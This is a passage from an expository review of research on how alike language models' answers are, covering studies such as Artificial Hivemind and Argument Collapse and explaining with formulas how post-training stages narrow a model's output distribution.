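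The people in the first step matter because a model can't list answers it doesn't know, and a long list tends to fill up with weak entries. Some acceptable answers may also be better than others. Agents asked to recommend the best treatment for a patient may rightly converge on one of ten acceptable treatments, so the instructions should specify whether to find the best answer or cover the alternatives. If the agents' separate answers cover most of the list but their answers after discussion do not, the discussion has narrowed the range.

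## How alike the answers of one model and of different models are

Several research teams have measured how often models give the same few answers to questions with many possible answers. The models responded without seeing one another's answers, so none could have influenced another.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues searched a collection of people's conversations with chatbots for queries with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a motto or a product description, and found about 26,000. They selected 100 of these and had people confirm that each was open-ended. They then had each of more than 70 models answer every query 50 times. The main results cover 25 of these models.

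The models sampled at a temperature of 1 with top-p sampling, in which the decoder keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the customer-support example at temperature 1, the top two options add up to 0.84 and the top three to 0.98, so the decoder would keep three and never choose "Deny request". These settings cut off the least likely tokens at every step, although Jiang and colleagues describe the settings as highly random.

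For each model and query, the researchers computed the mean cosine similarity among the 50 responses. It exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases and 0.9 in 44 percent. Different models also gave similar responses to the same query, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models reached 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81, although three separate companies built these models.

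Some responses shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." But the Qwen models come from one company, and the study compared so many responses that some matches could be coincidence. With 25 models and 50 responses each, every query yields 750,000 pairs of responses from different models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people would also give identical answers if asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a". The examples show that exact matches occur, but not that they are unusually frequent.

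Jiang and colleagues measured how far the models' answers mix by pooling all 1,250 responses to a query and counting how many models had written the 50 most similar ones. The average was about eight. If each model's answers resembled only one another, all 50 could come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 responses drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

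Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, a method designed to increase variety. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, in this case one tenth. If the top token has a probability of 0.9, another token needs at least 0.09, but if the top token has only 0.1, then 0.01 is enough. More tokens can therefore qualify when none stands out. Even with this method and a temperature of 2, similarity exceeded 0.7 in 81 percent of cases and 0.8 in 61 percent. The researchers concluded that the remedy has to come from the way developers train models.

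With ordinary sampling, the corresponding shares were 92 and 79 percent. If both tests covered the same models, the responses were more varied with min-p sampling and a higher temperature, but the comparison can't show which of the two changes was responsible.

### How similar different ideas are

These figures should be compared with a same-prompt baseline, which is the similarity between responses that answer one prompt with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues shared responses from 43 of the original study's models to 50 of its queries, and Schaeffer and colleagues used them to measure this baseline in two ways. First, they used a program to cluster the responses by their embeddings and compared responses from different clusters. Second, they had a language model read 100 responses to each of 15 prompts and label each response's main idea. The median similarity between responses with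 different ideas was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labels. The table shows how often such pairs passed the two thresholds, next to the min-p result.

| Responses to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to clustering | 61% | 32% |
| All responses of one model, min-p sampling | 81% | 61% |

Two responses can therefore have a similarity above 0.8 even when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues reported comes from answering the same prompt. But pairs of responses from the original study exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this difference is real.

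The size of the difference is less certain. The original study's text describes the 61 percent as a share of response pairs, but the chart's caption describes an average for each prompt. A prompt with an average of 0.82 counts as above 0.8 even if 40 percent of its pairs fall below 0.8. If the figure refers to averages, the comparison mixes two kinds of quantity, and the ratio for pairs may well be smaller. Other evidence also supports a difference. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave 12 metaphor topics to 15 mostly newer models, the mean similarity within a model was 0.805, about 0.1 above the level for different ideas.

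The evidence that answers share ideas is weaker when they come from different models. The average similarity between two models' answers ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and answers with different ideas also score about 0.71. Answers from a pair of models near 0.71 may therefore have few ideas in common, though those from a pair near 0.82 probably share many.

### One dominant metaphor

The original study's best-known illustration charts responses to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Such a chart reduces each embedding from a long list of numbers to two coordinates. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this for their 12 topics, the two coordinates captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation among the responses, so points that look close together on the chart may be far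 apart in the full embeddings. Three clustering methods that used many more coordinates found more than two clusters for every topic.

Reading the metaphors shows that the models have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appears in 80.5 percent of the 750 new responses and in 90.2 percent of 2,150 responses from the original study. Weaving appears in 13.6 percent of the new responses but only 3.3 percent of the original ones, where the thief is more common at 4.5 percent. This corrects the description of the clusters, but the responses are no less concentrated on the river. Time also had the highest similarity within a model of all 12 topics, so it is a favourable example for anyone looking for repetition.

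Models already produce the rare metaphors occasionally, so a different prompt or sampling method might bring them out more often without retraining. Jiang and colleagues tested only one sampling method and no changes in training, so their results don't show that training has to change. Schaeffer and colleagues report that a reanalysis of human ratings found no diversity advantage for min-p sampling, and that rewording the prompt raised several diversity scores.

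In an October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues made more cautious claims about the clusters, the baseline and methods that need no retraining, but the main similarity figures did not change. Neither team has a usable set of human responses, so their dispute cannot settle whether models repeat one another more than people do.

### People and models on creativity tests

Sharing a prompt also makes people's answers more alike, so comparing models with people removes much of the baseline problem. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main comparison used only seven of the models, each from a different developer, so that related models would not inflate the similarity. The table gives the mean cosine distance between different people's answers and between different models' answers. A higher number means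 more variety.

| Test | Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | List creative uses for a common object, such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | Start from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | Name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were more alike than people's on every test. But individually they were about as original as people's, scoring slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on the third. Someone who asks one model once would therefore have no reason to suspect that other models give much the same answer.

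Part of the gap on the uses test comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the original. They also changed the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. Asking for novel and bold answers raised the models' distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the figure for people. Asking for bland and unoriginal answers also raised it, to 0.492.

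Choosing models from different developers made almost no difference to how alike the answers were. On a version of the uses test with ten objects, five of Meta's Llama models had a mean distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models. However, seven models make only 21 pairs, and the models all date from 2024 or earlier. The human figures look more reliable, because people who took the same tests in person before chatbots became common gave answers that varied about as much. Participants' use of chatbots is therefore unlikely to have distorted the result.

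### Arguments in public debates

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, studied essays on contested public questions, which are closer to the reasoned answers that agents exchange in a discussion than lists of uses for a fork are. Their main source was Room for Debate, a former New York Times feature in which the newspaper invited several people to write short essays on one question. They took 1,039 essays from 195 debates and had five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, answer the same questions. Each model wrote as many separate essays as there were human writers.

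Another language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments in a debate overlapped substantially. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs, and each agreed with the model on 93 percent of them.

An argument counts as unique if no other argument in its group overlaps with it. Because large groups offer more chances of a match, the researchers calculated the rate for samples of equal size. If an argument has d matches in a group of n, the chance that a random sample of m arguments that includes it contains none of the matches is

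C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a group of nine writers, an argument with one match has a 35/70, or 50 percent, chance of being unique in a sample of five. The unique rate is the average of these chances over all arguments in the group.

The rate was 65.3 percent for people and 3.4 percent for models. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping essential hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took this position. Other writers argued that standards of cleanliness depend on culture, that advertisers had encouraged the obsession, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

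Two features of the design probably exaggerate the gap. Editors invited the human writers, presumably seeking disagreement, so nine people picked at random might have overlapped more. Also, one representative argument stood for all of each model's essays. Suppose each of five models makes the same argument in 60 percent of its essays, and each remaining essay makes an argument found in no other essay. If the representative is the most common argument, all five match and the unique rate is zero. Drawing one essay at random from each model would give a rate of about 42 percent.

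Comparing supporting reasons depends less on the editors' choice of opposing positions. In 16 debates, at least three people and all five models defended the same main argument. Among these essays, 41.0 percent of the people's supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. People more often cited a particular case, such as the damage from Hurricane Sandy, or a concrete measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. The models more often gave general principles and hedged recommendations. When Kim, Chang and colleagues gave a model the main argument, biography and tone of different human writers, its supporting reasons became more varied, but only 18.4 percent were unique.

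Asking for variety had a larger effect on main arguments. The researchers asked each model to write a set of essays at once and make them as different as possible. The unique rate then ranged from 45 percent for OpenAI's model to 82 percent for Google's, which is above the human rate. Even so, each model covered only about half of the human arguments. All five together covered 74 percent, including nearly every argument that several people had made but only 68 percent of those that a single person had made. Many of the models' arguments matched nothing in the human essays. That is not a flaw in itself, because each debate had only about five human writers on average, too few to exhaust the subject.

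Models may have seen the older debates during training, so the researchers checked six recent forums from another magazine, Boston Review. Most of the models had finished training before at least some of these forums appeared. The unique rates were 84.0 percent for people and 35.6 percent for models. The gap is smaller than in the newspaper debates, but memory of published essays is unlikely to explain it.

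Automatic judging could make the narrowing worse. Kim, Chang and colleagues had six automatic evaluators compare essays that made common arguments with essays that made unique ones, and all six preferred the common arguments more often than not. A group that uses such an evaluator to select its best contribution may therefore discard contributions that add something new.

### Claims in chatbot answers and web pages

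Web pages on a topic are a different kind of baseline, since they come from many writers. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models with Google search on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They gave every model 200 differently worded requests about each topic. A language model then split the responses into about 70 million single claims, and another program grouped claims with the same meaning.

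The researchers scored each model by the effective number of claims, which uses the same formula as the effective number of ideas. Larger samples contain more rare claims, so the researchers reduced the samples until each covered about the same estimated share of the claims its source would make. The first 40 search results often covered a smaller share, so the score for search results is a lower bound.

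Search still scored higher than every model, averaging 3,110 effective claims per topic. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 2,621. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), states that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7 percent less varied information than Google. This misstates the percentage. Search scored 18.7 percent higher than GPT-5, so GPT-5 scored about 16 percent lower than search.

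This gap is modest, given that it compares one model with up to 40 web pages. Most other models did much worse. Models that answered from memory were estimated to have about 940 effective claims, and about 660 more when they were given passages from web pages. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, except in the Qwen family.

Small models scored higher than large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and therefore favour fewer continuations. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes, since the score counts false claims as well as true ones. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that readers learn more.

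### Research ideas

The best-known figure for repetition in brainstorming comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which a model generated 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. An idea counted as a duplicate if its cosine similarity with any earlier idea on the topic exceeded 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off as the model generated more.

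To count toward this 5 percent, an idea had to differ from all the earlier ones, so even rare false matches would add up. If two different ideas had a 1 percent chance of scoring above 0.8, and these chances were independent, an idea compared with 300 others would have a 95 percent chance of counting as a duplicate. The 5 percent is therefore not the chance that a new idea is original. The model surely repeated itself a great deal, but the number 200 depends heavily on the threshold and the size of the pool.

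More recent work measures how narrow the range of ideas is without counting duplicates. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it, then asked nine models for a new idea based on the earlier papers' titles and abstracts. A language model then sorted the human and machine ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

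Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas, depending on the model, were motivated by connecting separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23 to 39 percent of the models' ideas and 5 percent of the human ones. The effective number of kinds of motivation, out of seven, was about 6.1 for people and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models. For methods, the effective number was 6.0 for people and between 4.1 and 5.5 for the models.

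The instructions may account for some of this. Chen, Zhao and Cohan told the models to look for gaps across the papers they received, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human authors had no such instruction and knew much more than a handful of abstracts. A fairer test would give researchers the same abstracts and request. The categories are also broad enough that two ideas in one category can have little else in common, so these results don't measure how often ideas are duplicates.

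### Whether models are growing more alike

Much of this evidence comes from models that are at least a generation old. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models released from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of content and form. They first asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of responses. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence gave a higher correlation of 0.61.

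They then collected at least 30 responses from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts. For every measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D_within is the average distance between responses of the same model to one prompt, D_between is the distance between responses of different models to one prompt, and D_random is the distance between responses drawn from all prompts and models. N is 1 if different models are as alike as copies of one model, and 0 if they are no more alike than random pairs.

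| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Way of closing the response | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Different models say similar things in different words, and each has its own habits for ending a response. But the value of 0.905 overstates how much content they share, because random pairs usually answer different prompts and are therefore a weak baseline, as in the Hivemind study. If the reference distance were 0.3, roughly the distance between different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, instead of 0.895, N would fall to about 0.62. This is only an illustration, because the two teams used different embedding programs. The distances themselves are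 easier to interpret. Responses from different models were about 1.7 times as far apart as responses from the same model.

Qiu and colleagues studied the trend over time by taking one model a year from each of five families. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The sentence-by-sentence distance between models rose by about 10 percent. The embedding distance fell by 10 percent, which alone would have suggested that the models were converging, but it tracks human judgments of meaning less well. These were mostly small open models whose sizes changed somewhat from year to year, so the largest commercial models may have developed differently.

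Differences in prompting may explain why Qiu and colleagues found growing repetition within a model, while Wright and colleagues found that newer models make more varied claims. Qiu and colleagues repeated each prompt word for word, whereas Wright and colleagues changed the wording of the request 200 times per topic. Newer models may respond more strongly to a change in wording and still vary less when the wording stays the same, as it does for copies of one model that receive identical instructions.

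## Why a model's answers concentrate on a few favourites

The models in these comparisons answered alone, so most of their similarity on questions with many good answers must come from training, which determines a model's output distribution. Developers usually train a chat model in four stages. They first train it to predict the next word in a large text collection, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of good answers, and preference optimisation trains it on judgments about which of two answers is better. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

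### Learning from examples

In next-word prediction, the training program adjusts the model so that the words that actually come next become more probable. Suppose that continuation i follows a passage with frequency p_i in the training text, and that the model gives it probability q_i. The average loss is

−Σ p_i ln q_i

and it is smallest when every q_i equals p_i. If eight in ten writers compare time to a river, a perfectly trained base model does so in 80 percent of its responses. This stage therefore passes on the favourites of the people who wrote the text, but in principle it doesn't strengthen them.

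Base models' answers vary a great deal. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten responses to each of 200 factual questions from each of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, then grouped responses that shared many pairs of adjacent letters. The base version produced an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the post-trained version produced 3.58. All ten responses fell into one group for 1 percent of questions with the base version and 28.5 percent with the post-trained version.

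Instruction tuning uses the same loss on a much smaller collection of prompts and answers, so the model's output distribution moves towards that of whoever wrote the answers, often other language models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. One version, Think, was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Afterwards, the mean cosine distance among 16 responses to the same prompt was 62 percent lower than the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

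A second version, Instruct, started from the narrowed Think model and was trained on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. After this stage its variety was only 38 percent below the base model's, so the second round of training restored some of what had been lost. The wider range of sources probably helped, but the new examples also differed in content and left out the worked reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

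### Reward with a penalty for change

For preference optimisation, raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use their choices to fit a reward r(y), a score that is higher for the kinds of response that raters choose. The training program then adjusts the model's distribution π to earn a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the distribution it started from, the reference distribution π_ref. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

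J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into J, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π*(y))

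The last sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that doesn't train a separate reward model, targets a distribution of the same form.

Dividing the probabilities of two responses a and b removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

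GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two conclusions from this ratio. First, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. With β = 0.001, an advantage of only 0.01 multiplies them by about 22,000. Second, if two responses earn the same reward, their relative odds stay as they were in the reference distribution, however weak the penalty, so training towards this optimum never makes a rare good answer more likely relative to an equally good common one.

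Whether the penalty protects variety depends partly on how variety is defined. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every option a nonzero probability if the reference distribution does, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it allows an answer to have a probability of one in 22,000, which a group of five or even fifty agents would almost never produce.

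### The preference for familiar text

So far nothing explains why the reward should favour the answers that were already common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the raters do. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and tend to judge it more truthful. If raters share this tendency, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues call typicality bias, the reward contains a bonus for probable text:

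r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the response's actual usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Inserting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

The second factor is the same for all equally useful responses, so training raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. Suppose a model can answer a question with three equally good ideas, which have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is twice β, the power is 3.

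| | Idea A | Idea B | Idea C | Two agents choose alike | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Cubed | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.008 | | |
| After rescaling | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.9 |

Idea A becomes much more common even though no rater thinks it is more useful than the others. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it should matter most for questions with many equally good answers.

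To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public collection. Raters had scored the two responses in each pair as equally correct and had also rated their overall helpfulness. Responses to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to receive higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

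The bias appears to be real, though part of it may be a reasonable preference for clear writing, since equally correct responses can differ in how well they explain something. These estimates also don't give the power to which training raises the probabilities, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response, and because β varies between training recipes. The 3 in the table is therefore only an illustration.

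### Rewards for correct answers

When a program checks the answers, every correct response earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, so the proportions among correct responses should not change. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference distribution restricted to correct responses. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct route with probability 0.6, by another with probability 0.3, and otherwise fails. At this optimum, the two routes have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The chance that two agents both succeed by the same route rises from 0.45 to 0.56, only because the failures disappear.

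Some developers, such as Olmo 3's, use no KL penalty at this stage. There is then no unique optimum, because a model that always takes the first route earns the full reward, and so does one that mixes the two. The outcome therefore depends on how training proceeds. In eight attempts at the problem, the first route succeeds 4.8 times on average and the second 2.4 times. The program reinforces the first route twice as often, which makes it still more common in the next round. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. A KL penalty opposes this pressure but has to be tuned carefully.

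In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through a set of problems and observed the effect. Between the fifth and the last pass, the model's success rate on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

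These two figures can move in opposite directions because a model that solves a problem with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. If the rare approaches that solve a problem become rarer and p falls from 1 to 0.1 percent, the average success rate hardly changes, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts drops from 92 to 23 percent.

By the end of training, 64 percent of the weight in the updates went to problems that the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16 percent. Further training on these problems could teach it little but still made its usual answers more likely. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its success rate over 256 attempts on difficult tests rose above the base model's. So the narrowing depends on which problems the training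 keeps using, and reinforcement learning can also add solutions.

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of responses, three common training algorithms concentrate nearly all probability on one solution strategy. A KL penalty of fixed strength can't always prevent this, because a large enough difference in reward between strategies outweighs it. In their experiments with two model families, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly under all five standard training recipes they tried, including one with a KL penalty.

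### Which stage removes the variety

Several teams have compared copies of a model from successive stages of training, and the table combines results for five models. For Olmo 3, it gives the mean cosine distance among responses as a share of the base model's. For Zephyr and Tülu 3, which Liu tested, it gives the number of groups among ten responses. The OLMo 2 row comes from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* by Jang, Kim and Lee (2026). They asked for random draws with stated probabilities and measured the share of probability that would have to move to match the request, so a higher figure is worse.

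| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | not used |
| Tülu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | not measured separately | 9.31 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that preference optimisation causes the large drop in variety, and cites Liu for the claim that instruction tuning preserves variety. Liu's figures support this only weakly. In Zephyr, the share of questions whose responses all fell into a single group rose most at the preference stage, but only from 1.5 to 4 percent, or from three to eight questions out of 200. The average number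 of groups fell by about the same amount at the instruction-tuning and preference stages, and in Tülu 3 it rose slightly after the later stages.

Liu's measure also depends on response length. When Liu cut off Qwen3-14B's responses at 40 tokens, the responses formed a single group for 32 percent of 50 questions, compared with 8 percent at 200 tokens. Short answers share more letter pairs whatever they say, so part of this decline doesn't reflect more varied ideas.

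The Olmo 3 results suggest that the training stages can't be judged separately. Preference optimisation removed 23 percent of the original variety from Instruct but only 4 percent from Think, perhaps because instruction tuning had already removed most of Think's variety. Both models ended with roughly a third of the base model's variety. The models that Karouzos and colleagues trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model kept 93 percent of its variety on average, but they solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think.

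The problem can also arise without preference optimisation. Mistral 7B's developers describe its post-training as instruction tuning alone, yet the model's distance from the requested probabilities rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after it. More training doesn't always increase this distance. A Qwen model trained on trillions of additional tokens of ordinary text and code, without instruction tuning, did slightly better than its base model.

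Jang and colleagues also took the difference between OLMo 2's weights before and after instruction tuning, multiplied it by factors below and above 1, and added the result to the base model's weights. The distance was 0.236 with a factor of 0, 0.317 with a factor of 1 and 0.410 with a factor of 1.25. The prompt stayed the same, so the change in weights must have caused the increase.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on only the correct responses to six sets of tasks with checkable answers. On mathematics, 57 to 64 percent of the loss remained, so correct solutions had also become more alike. On one set of programming tasks, less than 10 percent remained, and nearly all the lost variety had come from wrong programs. On tasks with formatting instructions, 83 percent remained.

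### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model that always gives the same answer may still contain information about other possible answers. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose option A with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 separate calls at temperature 1. When they reversed the probabilities, it chose B. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 0.7 and 0.3.

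Across five such tasks, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the 0.52 only to 0.43. A procedure for making a random choice needs a random number, and GPT-4o's numbers are far from random. It gave 42 in 78 percent of calls when asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52 percent when told not to pick 42.

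These tasks make describing a distribution look easier than it usually is, because the prompt already contains the right probabilities. A test with opinion surveys avoids this problem. GPT-4o answered 100 questions from American surveys in the role of 100 people who differed in age, education, party and other characteristics. The distance between the distribution of its answers and that of the real respondents was 0.46. When GPT-4o instead gave the distribution of opinion directly, without playing any roles, the distance fell to 0.22.

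Jang and colleagues also generated some of the role-played answers 50 times each, and in 57 percent of cases the answer was always the same. A person asked the same question 50 times would be fairly consistent too, so this repetition alone isn't a fault, but the roles together produced the wrong range of opinions. Giving agents different roles therefore doesn't guarantee that their answers will vary as real people's do, even when the model can describe that variation. Verbalized sampling, which a later section covers, uses such descriptions to get more varied answers.

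### Why raising the temperature does little

Raising a distribution to the power 3 is the same as sampling at a temperature of one third, so a temperature of 3 would restore the original probabilities if each answer were a single token. In practice, the measured gaps between the leading options' scores are often too large for this to work. Jang and colleagues found that, before sampling, the top two scores were 14 nats (natural-logarithm units) apart on some tasks. At temperature 1, this gap means odds of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million to one.

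Temperature divides the gap, so the odds at temperature T are e^(14/T). At T = 2, the highest value that the interface allows, they are still about 1,100 to one. Odds of 70 to 30 require

T = 14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 16.5

Such a temperature would ruin the text. Suppose the vocabulary contains 50,000 other tokens, each scoring 30 nats below the first option. Even at T = 2, the decoder would pick one or another of these tokens about 17 times as often as the second option. At T = 16.5, it would pick one of the two intended options only about once in 5,700 draws.

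The smallest gap that Jang and colleagues report is 3.75 nats, and there a temperature of 2 raises the second option's probability from about 2 to 13 percent. In Liu's tests on 50 questions, all five responses fell into one group for 62 percent of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and for 38 percent at 1.5. A higher temperature helps, but much repetition remains, as it did when Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2.

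Temperature may also affect wording more than ideas, because a model often has several nearly equivalent words to choose from even when one idea is far more probable than any other. On story prompts, Olmo 3's Think version used a much wider range of words than the base model, with a score of 0.80 compared with 0.23. But its stories were more alike, with a mean cosine distance of 0.20 compared with 0.54 for the base model.

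### Why models from different companies share favourites

Character names make shared favourites easy to see. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write stories in four languages. Models from Alibaba and Nvidia used the name Elara most often, models from Google and Mistral used Elias, and two from DeepSeek used Leo. In English stories, 18 percent of named characters were called Elara, whereas Jacob, the most popular name in the American birth records used for comparison, accounted for 0.7 percent.

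Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the origin of such a pattern. They asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story without further instructions, and collected 20,000 stories. Half contained a lighthouse, a quarter contained the name Elias, and 88.3 percent contained at least one of eleven typical words. The Allen Institute's model was a version of OLMo 3, whose training data is published, so they could search it. The table shows how often three of the words occur per million words of text.

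| Word | Published novels | Fiction on the web | Stories in post-training data | Stories by the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The eleven words are most concentrated in the post-training stories, but even there, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share was 3.0 percent in the instruction-tuning data, 8.0 percent in the preference data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data.

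Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate the evidence when they describe this as tracing the pattern from end to end. The search found documents that could have taught the model the pattern, but nobody has trained a model without them to see whether its stories still feature lighthouses. Some of the eleven words, such as "baker" and "mayor", are ordinary, so not all 3,053 stories resemble the typical one. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the accepted response where the data paired it with a rejected one. Comparing the accepted stories with the rejected ones would have shown whether the preference data favour the pattern.

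Hamilton and Mimno suspect that so few stories have such a large effect because training steers models towards these harmless ones and away from the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill many of the others. Sharpening could also contribute. Suppose that one name has a probability of 2 percent and 490 others have 0.2 percent each. Cubing and rescaling these probabilities gives the first name 67 percent. A name can therefore become a favourite without being common at the start, provided that every alternative is rarer. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

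Three causes could make different companies' models settle on the same favourites. The first is shared web text. Olmo 3's developers used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and other developers probably use much of the same material. This could explain why models favour old, widespread ideas such as time as a river, but it can't by itself explain the lighthouse keepers, who are rare on the web.

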